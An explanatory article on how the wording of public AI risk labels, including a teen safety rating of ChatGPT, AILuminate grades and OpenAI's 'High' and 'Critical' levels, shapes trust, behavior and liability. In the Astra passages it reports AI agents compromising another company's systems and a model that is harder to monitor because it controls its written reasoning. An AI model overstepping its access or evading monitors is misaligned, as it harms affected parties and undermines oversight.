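# How Wording Limits on Public AI Risk Labels Affect Trust, Liability and Behavior

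## What a public AI risk label is and who limits its wording

A public AI risk label is a word, grade, symbol or short sentence that an organization, called the rater, assigns and publishes to tell the public how risky an AI product or system is. Examples include a chatbot's safety grade, an age rating in an app store and a warning that a law requires a company to show. Labels are short because most of the people who need them, such as parents or a school's purchasing officer, will never read the tests behind them. Raters seldom choose the wording freely, because their own rules, app store policies, statutes, constitutional law and the prospect of lawsuits all limit it. These limits may affect how far people trust a system, how they use it and who is liable when it harms someone.

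On October 7, 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) shows that rating at the top of the page, above separate ratings for eight principles: two Unacceptable, four High and two Moderate. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, had launched protections for 13- to 17-year-olds in August. The detailed findings are more mixed than the headline. According to the full text of the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot generally refused to supply self-harm methods or play out sexual scenes, but it failed to point to any crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists had decided beforehand that a teenager needed one.

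The label soon circulated without those details. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) quoted the Institute's head, Tom Siegel, as saying "ChatGPT is not safe for kids to use," which is blunter than any wording on the Institute's rating scale. OpenAI objected to the testing itself, arguing in the statement that accompanies Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) that most of the tests may have ended before parental controls were fully active. The Institute had only two words to summarize thousands of test results, and parents, reporters and the developer each used those words differently. The case raises the questions of what a label may say and how its readers act on it.

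### The parts of a label

It helps to take a label apart, because people who argue about one are often arguing about different pieces of it.

The assessment is the testing and judgment behind the label. For ChatGPT, the Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. The mental-health set had 390 distinct prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists marked 201 of them as calling for a crisis resource, and testers checked whether each reply named a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource. The replies did so 77% of the time before the launch and 74% after. The Institute's minimum for detecting clear crisis disclosures is 95%.

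The category is the level to which the rater assigns the product. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out a grid with five degrees of consequence and five of likelihood. The 25 cells are grouped into five levels, and six cells fall in the top one. A severe harm goes there unless it is "unlikely", and a "significant" harm does once it is probable. The rating is coarse because it sorts many different risks into a few categories. The grid does not fully determine the ratings, which the Institute describes as the judgment of its researchers and advisors, "not the mechanical output of a formula."

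The Institute names its five risk categories Minimal, Low, Moderate, High and Unacceptable. The first four describe an amount of risk, while "Unacceptable" means that nobody should tolerate it. The Institute could rename its top level "Very High" or "Level 5" without rerunning any tests or changing the grid, and much of the dispute over wording constraints is about whether such a change would matter.

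A label's definition can differ greatly from the ordinary meaning of the word. "Good" on AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, means that a system gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system.

The last element is the disclaimer, which limits what a reader should conclude. The Institute concedes that it never calculated how far its scorers agreed with one another, that it tested only from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests. The Institute puts "Unacceptable Risk" at the top of the page and these caveats in the methodology.

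Any of these parts can change without the others. Common Sense Media (2025) had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" the previous October, and the rating was worse a year later at least partly because the assessment had become broader. In the meantime, the Institute had merged its general test plan with a separate one for mental-health support, a use it had already rated Unacceptable in November 2025, and had added new tests for severe harms. It warns that the two assessments do not directly measure how the product changed, so the worse rating alone does not show that ChatGPT became more dangerous.

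### Who limits the wording

A wording constraint is any rule or pressure that limits which words a label may use or how others may quote it. These constraints come from five main sources.

The rater's own rules are the first limit on a label's wording. The Institute's testers cannot write "probably fine for a 17-year-old with an involved parent", because the scale has no such level. Raters also limit how others repeat their labels. Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, a company that advertises its grade must state the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system tested and the date it looked up the result. It may not publish results from the practice tests.

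Anyone who needs a platform has to follow its rules. When Apple began letting American apps link to outside payment pages in 2024, it required developers to show a warning screen that Apple had written.

Statutes can dictate a message. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user, to disclose that these chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors." Unlike an ordinary label, this disclosure is not based on an assessment, puts every companion chatbot in the same category, and relies on the word "suitable", which the act does not define. The wording is also hedged twice, with "may" and "some". A chatbot covered by the statute could carry both this disclosure and the Institute's "Unacceptable Risk" label for all minors. Legislators can also limit chatbots directly.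 Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed further bills in September 2026 that limit chatbot sessions.

Constitutional law limits what a legislature can require private parties to say. In the United States such a requirement is called compelled speech, and courts accept it most readily when the message is factual and uncontroversial. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014, and again in 2015, that regulators could not make companies describe their own products as not found to be "conflict free". The limit applies to governments, so the Institute, a private body, is free to call ChatGPT an unacceptable risk, but a state that ordered OpenAI to print the same words on its login page would probably have to defend the order in court.

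Fear of being sued is the hardest of the five to document, since a rater that softened a word on legal advice has little reason to publish the advice. The closest public evidence is the disclaimer. MLCommons refuses responsibility for any service that readers "may choose to use or choose not to use" because of its results. That covers customers who relied on a favorable grade and customers who stayed away because of a harsh one, which shows that somebody considered lawsuits over either kind of grade. The disclaimer is not evidence that this concern changed any grade's name.

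### Trust, behavior and liability

Wording could affect three outcomes, and researchers measure each of them differently.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Researchers usually measure it with survey scales, on which people rate their agreement with statements such as "I can depend on this system." A higher score isn't always better, because a good label should produce calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, start from that standard and report mixed results from earlier work: one experiment found that trust labels raised people's trust in AI, and another found no such effect. They interviewed 16 practitioners about prototype labels modeled on the European Union's energy labels, and found that the credibility of the labeling authority and usability influenced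 trust most. This is thin support for claims about risk labels, because the prototypes graded performance and energy use instead of danger, and eleven of the sixteen practitioners rated themselves as AI engineers or experts.

Still, the point about authority applies to the ChatGPT rating, because the Institute takes money from companies whose products it evaluates, including OpenAI. The Associated Press noted this in a report that ABC News published as *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The Institute says it keeps full editorial control. Some readers will trust its labels less because of the funding, while others may find a harsh rating of a funder more believable.

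Behavior is what people and organizations do, for example whether a parent closes an account, a customer buys, a deployer (an organization that puts an AI system to use, such as a school, bank or hospital) goes ahead, or the developer changes the product. Sales figures, usage logs and procurement records measure it better than surveys that ask what people would do. Even when someone visibly reacts, the label may not be the cause. After OpenAI saw a draft of the assessment, it told the Institute that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it then added the requirement to a help page. The findings seem to have prompted that change, and the words "Unacceptable Risk" may have added nothing. Repeating a label is also different from acting on it. CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health*, a blog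 post from California's school boards association, passed the earlier "unacceptable" verdict on to its readers, but that is not a decision by any school.

Liability determines who pays after harm. It can be measured by judgments, settlements, damages and dismissed claims. Under the California act, a person injured by a violation can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees. An operator that omits the line about minors therefore risks liability under the act. Including the line does not shield the operator from liability under other laws, because the act expressly leaves duties under those laws in place. Raters and deployers also face risks. A user might blame a rater for a grade that was too lenient, a developer might blame it for one that was too harsh, and a school that adopted a poorly rated system might have to explain why.

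### Neutral words, evaluative words and risk laundering

A neutral label, such as "contains violence" or "Level 3", describes or classifies without advising or alarming. An evaluative label, such as "unsafe", "Poor" or "not recommended for minors", judges or advises. The distinction is not always sharp. "High Risk" marks a position on a scale, but few parents would read it as only that, and "Good" is evaluative even when it is defined by a simple ratio.

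Risk laundering occurs when a label's wording leads readers to act as if the risk were lower than the evidence behind the label shows. To test for it, researchers can show the label to one group of readers and a plain account of the evidence to a similar group, then ask both to make the same decision, such as whether a 14-year-old may use the product unsupervised. If the group that saw only the label acts as if the risk were lower, the label has laundered risk, and if it acts as if the risk were higher, the label has exaggerated it. To find out whether the word caused the difference, rather than the coarseness of the category, researchers can show a third group the same category under a different word.

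This test does not depend on anyone's intentions, and a rater can disguise risk using only accurate language. It also doesn't check the evidence, so a label that faithfully conveys a bad assessment passes even though it misleads people.

The ChatGPT case shows how easily an accusation of this kind can go beyond the evidence. The Institute complains that OpenAI described most of its teen features in terms that parents would read as more protective than the features proved to be. One of them is Study Hours, a schedule that a parent can set so that a teenager's new chats start in a tutoring mode. A teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from the message. The Institute grants that OpenAI's help page accurately describes the feature as a choice about when new chats start in the mode, so the charge is that parents will misread neutral, correct wording. They may well do so, but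 the Institute tested the chatbot and not parents, so it has evidence of how the feature works but not of how parents read the description.

### Three positions

Some people argue that neutral words keep a label accurate and credible. They think a rater should report what it found and leave the judgment to readers, who know their own circumstances. In their view, evaluative words draw the rater into disputes about standards, and readers who reject the standard then dismiss the finding too. The dispute over Study Hours is consistent with this view. OpenAI and the Institute agree on what happens when a teenager deletes the prefix, but OpenAI calls the flexibility deliberate and the Institute calls it a failure. Fried traced their disagreement to different ideas of what the safeguard is for. If this view is right, neutral labels should produce better-calibrated trust and fewer disputes over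 the facts.

Opponents of neutral wording argue that it hides risk, because people read labels for judgments they cannot make themselves. Someone who has never seen a crisis-referral test does not know whether 74% is a good score, and may assume it is if the label only describes the result. Similarly, the Institute refuses to average its scores because strengths in some areas could then offset "failures in life-or-death ones." If the opponents are right, readers of neutral labels will underestimate risks that the rater's evidence shows to be serious.

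The third position is that a label's words matter less than the consequences tied to its category. On this view, a "Level 5" label will keep a product out of classrooms if school districts may not buy anything at Level 5, while an "Unacceptable" label will do little if nothing follows from it. People who hold this position would expect behavior to change little when a rater renames a category, but to shift when a law, a store or an insurer attaches a penalty to it.

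Each of these hypotheses could be right about a different outcome. For example, a word might affect trust but not purchases, or it might matter only in court.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Rating documents show which words raters chose and what they knew at the time, but not how readers interpreted those words. Researchers can use theory to work out when a rater would gain from making its categories less precise, but their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about what raters and readers want. Controlled experiments come closest to the test for risk laundering, because the researcher can hold the risk fixed and change only the word. However, participants often make hypothetical choices about products they will never use.

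A natural experiment is a real event that changes one factor and leaves the others alone, and clean ones are rare. The Institute called the August launch a natural experiment but listed a possible change of model among its limitations. ChatGPT's move from "High" to "Unacceptable" would be no better for studying wording, because the test plan changed at the same time. Field observation records what companies and customers did after a label appeared, but the label's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the press coverage and the findings themselves, as with OpenAI's help page. Court cases show which words judges will let a state require and who paid in the disputes that reached a ruling. Many disputes settle first, often on private terms.

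## The words AI raters and developers use

Two raters can use the same word on a label to mean different things. MLCommons publishes unusually exact definitions for AILuminate, its benchmark that grades chatbots Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent. A chatbot earns "Excellent" only if at most 0.1% of its answers violate the benchmark's safety standard. The other four grades compare the chatbot with a reference system, so the meaning of "Good" depends on how safe that system is.

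### What "Good" means on AILuminate

In the official test, a chatbot answers 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as self-harm, hate and defamation. A group of AI models checks each answer against the written standard. The chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the standard.

MLCommons bases the reference on small models that are relatively easy to obtain, with fairly open licenses and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It picks the two that give the fewest harmful answers and uses the higher of their two rates as the reference, so at least two small models are certain to earn a "Good" or better.

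Suppose the reference gives harmful answers to 2% of the prompts. "Good" runs from half that rate to one and a half times it, which is 1% to 3%. A chatbot with a rate of 2.9% gives about 348 harmful answers to the hidden prompts and earns a "Good". "Poor" starts at 6%, or 720 harmful answers, and "Excellent" allows only 12. The ranges move with the reference:

| Reference's rate | Very Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
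|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | up to 0.5% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 1.5% to 3% | 3% or more |
| 2% | up to 1% | 1% to 3% | 3% to 6% | 6% or more |
| 4% | up to 2% | 2% to 6% | 6% to 12% | 12% or more |

A chatbot that gives harmful answers to 5% of the prompts, 600 in all, would be rated Poor if the reference's rate were 1%, Fair if it were 2% and Good if it were 4%.

The reference is more likely to improve than to get worse, since a safer small model would replace one of the current two, and the designers expect the standard to rise this way. But if MLCommons wrote harder prompts for a new version, the reference and the chatbots would probably all give more harmful answers, and a chatbot could double its rate of harmful answers and keep its grade. Once the reference's rate fell to 0.2%, the "Very Good" grade would disappear, because any chatbot with half as many harmful answers would already qualify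 as "Excellent".

The MLCommons FAQ also explains "Good" in words, but in two different ways. One answer equates the grade with "a competitive level of safety", and the next with "the minimum acceptable level of safety". A competitive chatbot is about as safe as its rivals, which can be true even if none of them is safe enough. The grade's calculation supports only "competitive", because the designers never set an acceptable rate of harmful answers. If "Good" is the minimum, then "Fair" is unacceptable, although most people would take "fair" to mean passable.

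The designers tuned the AI models that check the answers to miss as few harmful ones as possible, so these models wrongly flag many harmless answers. Some of the 348 would probably be false alarms. The designers point out that false alarms also inflate the reference's rate, which removes much of the error from the comparison.

Grading against a reference doesn't remove all the error from the checking models. If they wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers, a reference with a true rate of harmful answers of 2% would score 2.98%. A chatbot with a true rate of 3.2% deserves a "Fair", but it would score about 4.17%, which is 1.4 times the reference, and get a "Good". A chatbot with a true rate of 0.9% deserves a "Very Good", but it would score about 1.89% and also get a "Good". False alarms at the same rate for every system push grades toward the middle. They also put "Excellent" out of reach, because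 a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would still score 1%.

There is still a good case for relative grades. Contractors wrote the prompts to cover hazardous situations, so a rate of 2.9% doesn't mean that 2.9% of ordinary conversations go wrong, and readers who saw only the percentage could easily misread it. A comparison with other systems on the same prompts is easier to interpret, and it is what a company choosing between two chatbots needs. But a school deciding whether to allow any chatbot at all needs to know whether chatbots as a group are safe enough, which a relative grade can't show. The designers wanted the single grade to serve both, since they hoped it would help nontechnical people decide whether to release, buy or permit a system.

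MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems from 2024. Four received Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none received Excellent. The Poor grade went to OLMo, an older open model that the designers had included as a control.

Each of these overall grades pools all 12 hazards. In the example, 200 of the 348 harmful answers could concern self-harm, a 20% failure rate on that hazard, and the overall grade would still be "Good". MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so a careful reader could discover the problem, but a company that advertises its overall grade doesn't have to mention it.

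### Rules for quoting a grade

The details that must accompany a quoted AILuminate grade mostly make the quotation more accurate. The name of the tested system matters because a filter can change the grade. Two models from the French company Mistral earned "Fair" on their own and "Good" when a filter moderated their output, so "Mistral Large is rated Good" would be misleading without mention of the filter. The version matters because a different version could have a different reference, and the language matters because MLCommons grades English and French separately.

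The date MLCommons asks for is the day the company looked up the result, which may be long after the test. A company could look up a 2024 grade in December 2026 and print the later date beside it. MLCommons describes "Good" as competitive "given the present state of the art", so readers would naturally assume that the grade referred to the state of the art in 2026.

MLCommons calls the safety benchmark v1.0 on its main page and v1.1 in its FAQ, and both pages mention English and French. A separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, is still a draft numbered v0.5.

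MLCommons does not require a company that advertises its grade to state the rate of harmful answers, the definition of the grade, the lowest hazard grade or the margin of error, which can span more than one grade. An advertisement could therefore follow the rules and still leave out everything a reader would need to tell a strong "Good" from a weak one.

The ban on publishing unofficial results helps keep public grades accurate and also benefits the rater. Developers have the 12,000 practice prompts, so one could train its chatbot on them and get a misleadingly high practice grade. Developers may still share practice results internally if they mark them as unofficial. But the ban also covers bad results. An independent researcher who ran the practice test on a popular chatbot and got a "Poor" could not publish that grade under MLCommons' terms. Because MLCommons designed the practice test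 to produce scores close to the official ones, the public could miss useful information.

Companies also may not compare an AILuminate grade with the result of any other benchmark. AILuminate results are comparable only if they come from the same benchmark, version and language. This restriction makes sense because a "Good" and an 85 out of 100 on another test have no common unit, but it also prevents companies from presenting the grade beside evidence that would qualify it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), every model tested became less safe under jailbreak prompts, including several leading models that had earned "Good" or "Very Good" in standard use. MLCommons did not name the models in its report on the draft jailbreak test, so readers could not match a model's grade to its performance under attack.

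Users may combine several AILuminate results into their own score if they cite each official grade, explain the method and do not call the outcome official. This is a fairly lenient accuracy rule.

Other rules mainly protect MLCommons. Every quotation needs a footnote saying who owns the trademark, which doesn't help readers. Companies may not imply that MLCommons endorses them. This rule also protects readers, because it keeps companies from presenting a test result as a seal of approval. MLCommons provides the grades "as is", with no warranty, and tells readers that they use them at their own risk. That is hard to reconcile with the FAQ, where MLCommons promotes grades that organizations can "immediately" incorporate into their decisions, although it also advises them not to rely on the benchmark alone.

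### Letter grades and risk levels

A letter grade looks more familiar than "Good" but can be harder to interpret. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, gives letter grades to AI companies instead of products. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and "existential safety", meaning preparation for extreme risks from future AI. Each expert covered only some of the domains, and nobody told them how much weight to give each indicator.

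The letters stand for numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. It asked reviewers to hold each company to absolute standards, regardless of its size or country. Unlike under AILuminate, the best company can therefore get a low grade, and Anthropic came first with a C+.

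A small difference in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth on the usual American scale. The results table lists its grade as a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, but the accompanying text lists it as a C+, which would mean the grade had not changed.

Averaging matters even more. Anthropic earned a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, a gap that readers can't see in its overall C+. If each company's overall grade were its worst domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Under the actual method, only three companies received an F. Neither method is obviously right, but readers who see only the overall grade can't tell which one the rater used.

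An F may also reflect poor transparency rather than poor safety practice. The reviewers relied mainly on public information, so a company that did careful work in secret could look much like one that did none. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the two problems are difficult to tell apart.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) defines its letter grades more explicitly. They apply to the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The six tiers run from A for "gold standard" to F for "substandard". Each tier's description covers how far a document meets a criterion, how much room for improvement remains and whether the effort matches the stakes. The paper recommends grading each criterion separately because a single overall score would lose important nuances, though separate grades are much harder to fit in a headline than a C+.

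The Youth AI Safety Institute defines its five levels by the severity and likelihood of harm, and its grid has some less obvious consequences:

| Consequence | Possible levels, from an unlikely harm to an expected one |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Minimal to Low |
| Limited | Minimal to Moderate |
| Considerable | Low to High |
| Significant | Moderate to Unacceptable |
| Severe | High to Unacceptable |

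Researchers can never rate a "considerable" harm "Unacceptable", even if they expect it to happen, and they must rate a "severe" harm at least "High", even if it is unlikely. "Moderate" covers both limited harms that will probably happen and significant harms that probably won't, which a parent might reasonably treat differently. The rating therefore depends heavily on whether a researcher calls a harm "considerable" or "significant", and on what counts as "infrequent" or "occasional". The published method gives no percentages for these frequency terms.

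These levels are absolute, so a product doesn't improve its rating by being safer than its rivals. Besides how the product behaves, the Youth AI Safety Institute considers how many young people use it and whether families can turn a risky feature off. A failure rate the institute would tolerate in a niche product may be too high in one with millions of users, so two chatbots that behave identically could receive different ratings.

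Because there is no averaging, one severe harm that occurs often enough sets the overall level. The Youth AI Safety Institute says it does not expect perfection, but it prefers vigilance to precision where one missed warning sign could be fatal. Its ratings will therefore tend to be harsher than AILuminate's, even for products with the same faults. The institute would probably give an "Unacceptable" to the chatbot in the earlier example, which got a "Good" despite giving 200 harmful answers about self-harm.

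### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

Developers also rate their own models, and they need words their staff can act on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "High" and "Critical" for capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. A "Critical" capability opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent.

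OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A chatbot that endangered several hundred teenagers would not reach that scale. The Youth AI Safety Institute could therefore rate a product an "Unacceptable Risk" while it fell short of OpenAI's "High", without either organization being wrong.

Some of the thresholds include a comparison with a fixed year. In biology, a "High" model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. In self-improvement, a "High" model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Because the baseline is fixed, a capability that was "High" last year is still "High" when every company has it, whereas AILuminate's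 reference is not tied to a fixed year.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes reducing the framework's levels to "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. As a result, a model below "High" has no level, whereas a public rating scale would normally offer a "Low" or "Moderate".

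OpenAI can change its commitments without changing the words on its scale. It says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized this provision and the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule their internal safety advisers. OpenAI can also remove a risk from the scale. In the same 2025 revision, it moved persuasion, such as the use of its models in political campaigning, to other policies, so a model can no longer be rated "High" or "Critical" for persuasion.

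The word "Critical" had its first real use in 2026, with OpenAI's model Astra. OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, was still on hold. By then it had also paused other training for two weeks, partly because its AI agents had compromised systems at the company Hugging Face.

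OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the formal designation on September 1. OpenAI's evidence included working attacks that Astra had built against a hardened browser and operating system using previously undiscovered flaws. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm to allow release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier but was still holding back some smaller ones.

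Two days after the designation, OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work. So the burdensome restrictions began while the official wording was still "cannot rule out", and the company confirmed the "Critical" label only once it believed it had met the conditions for release. This is some evidence that a risk category tied to commitments can slow a developer down. But the Hugging Face incident would probably have caused some of the delay anyway, and OpenAI itself judged both the category and the safeguards.

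On OpenAI's scale, "Critical" describes what a model could do with the right tools and access, before safeguards, though an outsider may take it as a reason not to release the product at all. OpenAI gives its judgment of the remaining risk in a separate phrase, "sufficiently minimize", which is not on the scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) helps by explaining "Critical" in plain language near the top of the page. It also reports a finding that no level on the scale reflects, which is that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read.

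Much of the rest of OpenAI's safety reporting on Astra is relative. The company describes the model as more robust and better aligned than its predecessor. For example, in a test of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. "More robust" is accurate, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. As with AILuminate's "Good", a reader needs the number to know how much risk is left.

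OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, but it was still using the 2025 thresholds when it released Astra.

### Numbered levels and legal categories

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, in which a higher number means stricter precautions. A numbered level sounds neutral and directs attention to the safeguards instead of the danger, but newcomers can't tell from the number whether Level 3 is alarming. Anthropic has also used the phrase "very low" for the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work. Such phrases are easier to understand at first sight but less precisely defined than a level on a published scale.

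The commitments behind a neutral number can still change. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies' but criticized the company for replacing a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did.

Lawmakers usually assign legal category names according to a system's use, not its test results. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, much like the Youth AI Safety Institute's grid, but a system can be "high-risk" without anyone scoring it on those two measures. The act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and grading exams, and a system for one of these uses is "high-risk" unless an exception applies. How well a hiring tool works does not change its category. The act will require providers of high-risk systems to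 manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

South Korea's AI Basic Act uses "high-impact" for AI that could significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy and lending. Companies must tell users in advance that a service relies on such a system. "Impact" suggests that the effects could be serious without suggesting that harm is likely, and an impact can be good. A hospital could tell patients that it uses a high-impact diagnostic system without appearing to admit that the system is dangerous, which would be harder with "high-risk".

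The definitions differ most in their consequences. OpenAI and the lawmakers attach duties to their terms, but the independent raters attach no consequences to theirs, so any effect has to come from how readers respond.

| Word | Definition | Relative or absolute | Consequence attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" (AILuminate) | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate of harmful answers | Relative to the two best small open models | None |
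| "Excellent" (AILuminate) | At most 0.1% harmful answers | Absolute | None |
| "C+" (AI Safety Index) | An average of expert grades worth about 2.3 to 2.7 points out of 4.3 | Absolute, by the reviewers' judgment | None |
| "Unacceptable" (Common Sense Media) | A significant harm that is at least probable, or a severe harm that is more than unlikely | Absolute, with allowance for how many young people use the product | None |
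| "High" (OpenAI) | A capability that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Absolute, sometimes measured from a 2021 or 2024 baseline | Safeguards before release |
| "Critical" (OpenAI) | A capability that opens a new kind of route to severe harm | Absolute, sometimes measured from a 2024 baseline | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| "High-risk" (EU) | A system for a use that the law lists, unless an exception applies | Absolute, by type of use | Legal duties for providers, including risk management and human oversight |
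| "High-impact" (South Korea) | A system that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in a listed field | Absolute, by type of use | Legal duties, including advance notice to users |

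## What theory says about rating risk in a few words

Raters and developers use scales with only a few levels, but the risks of AI systems vary much more finely, so every scale loses information. Weather forecasters have worked out when that loss matters, and economists have studied why a rater might accept it.

### What a shared word costs

A coarse rating partitions the range of possible risks, dividing it into groups that don't overlap. The reader learns which group a system belongs to, but not where it falls within that group.

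Suppose a company is deciding whether to deploy a customer-service chatbot. Deploying it is worth 10 (in thousands of dollars) before any incident costs, and a serious incident would cost 100. If the chance of an incident is p, deploying is worth 10 − 100p on average, so the company should deploy when p is below 10%. If three equally common systems have incident chances of 2%, 8% and 20%, deploying them is worth 8, 2 and −10 on average.

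If each system has its own word, the company deploys the two safer ones and its average payoff is (8 + 2 + 0) / 3, or 3.33. If the rater calls both the 8% and the 20% system "Moderate", a company that reasons correctly takes the word to mean an average risk of 14%, turns both systems down and averages 2.67. A company that takes "Moderate" to mean 8% deploys all three systems and averages 0, the same as it could get with no labels. Merging the 2% and 8% systems under "Low" does not change the payoff, because the company deploys both either way.

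So merging two levels loses nothing when both lie on the same side of the reader's threshold. If the threshold falls between them, a careful reader has to treat them alike. Its loss is then either the value of the safer systems it turns down or the damage from the riskier ones it accepts, whichever is smaller. In the example these are 0.67 and 3.33, so the careful company turns both systems down and loses 0.67. The company that misreads the word loses 3.33, five times as much.

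A more alarming word would have protected the second company, because a reader who thinks the shared word means 20% also turns both systems down. But whether that word is better overall depends on how common each system is. If there were ten 8% systems for every 20% one, the average risk would be 9.1%, and a careful company would deploy them all. The alarming word would then keep it from using systems that are worth having on average. To interpret "Moderate" correctly, readers need to know the mix of systems given that label, and few raters publish enough results to show it.

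### Deployers need different borders

Forecasters call this the cost-loss model. A user can spend C on protection against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L, and should do so when the event's probability exceeds C/L. The company protects itself by forgoing a chatbot worth 10, so its ratio is 10/100. These ratios vary widely. The paper that introduced the weather model *GenCast* (2023) focuses on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather, so the probability at which a user should act may be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

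Suppose a hospital gains the same 10 from a chatbot but would lose 250 in an incident, so its threshold is a 4% risk. The table shows average payoffs for the company and the hospital. When one word covers two risks, careful readers use the average and trusting readers assume the lower one.

| Words the rater uses | Careful company | Trusting company | Careful hospital | Trusting hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
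| A word for each system | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| One word for 8% and 20% | 2.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| One word for 2% and 8% | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 | −1.67 |

No two-word scale can serve both the company and the hospital, because the company needs the border between the words to fall between 8% and 20%, and the hospital needs it to fall between 2% and 8%. The scale that causes the company no loss is the worst one for the hospital. A hospital that trusts the label would be better off without it, since it would then deploy nothing and break even.

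One remedy is to set the borders for a particular use. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021), from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, proposes scoring forecasters against fixed probability thresholds that suit the use. It contrasts this with common scores whose best threshold changes from one forecast to the next. AILuminate's relative grades have a similar problem, because their borders move with the reference system while a hospital's threshold stays fixed.

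The forecasters' approach would be hard to apply to AI because there is no agreed probability of an incident. According to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), users who compare a forecast directly with their cost-loss ratio take it "at face value", which works if the forecast is reliable. Forecasters can check reliability by counting how often it rained on days with a 10% forecast. AI raters mostly count bad answers to test prompts, and whether those answers lead to real incidents depends on who uses the system, how often, and with what supervision. Two experts could start from the same 3% rate of harmful answers and estimate incident chances of 5% and 15%, which would lead the company to opposite decisions. So a rater that wanted to place its borders at the company's threshold would not know where on its own scale to put them.

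### Why a rater might use few words

Raters may use coarse scales, even if a finer one could only help a careful reader, because readers wouldn't believe a precise score from a rater whose interests differ from theirs. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model. A sender knows the truth and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. The message is "cheap talk", meaning that sending it doesn't in itself make the sender worse off and the receiver can't check it.

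Suppose a rater knows a system's safety, t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every level is equally likely. Readers want to treat the system according to t. The rater would like them to treat it as slightly safer than it is, at t + b, where b measures how far the rater leans toward developers. If readers believed exact scores, the rater would add b to each one. Readers would expect this and subtract b, and the rater would then want to add more, so exact scores can't remain credible.

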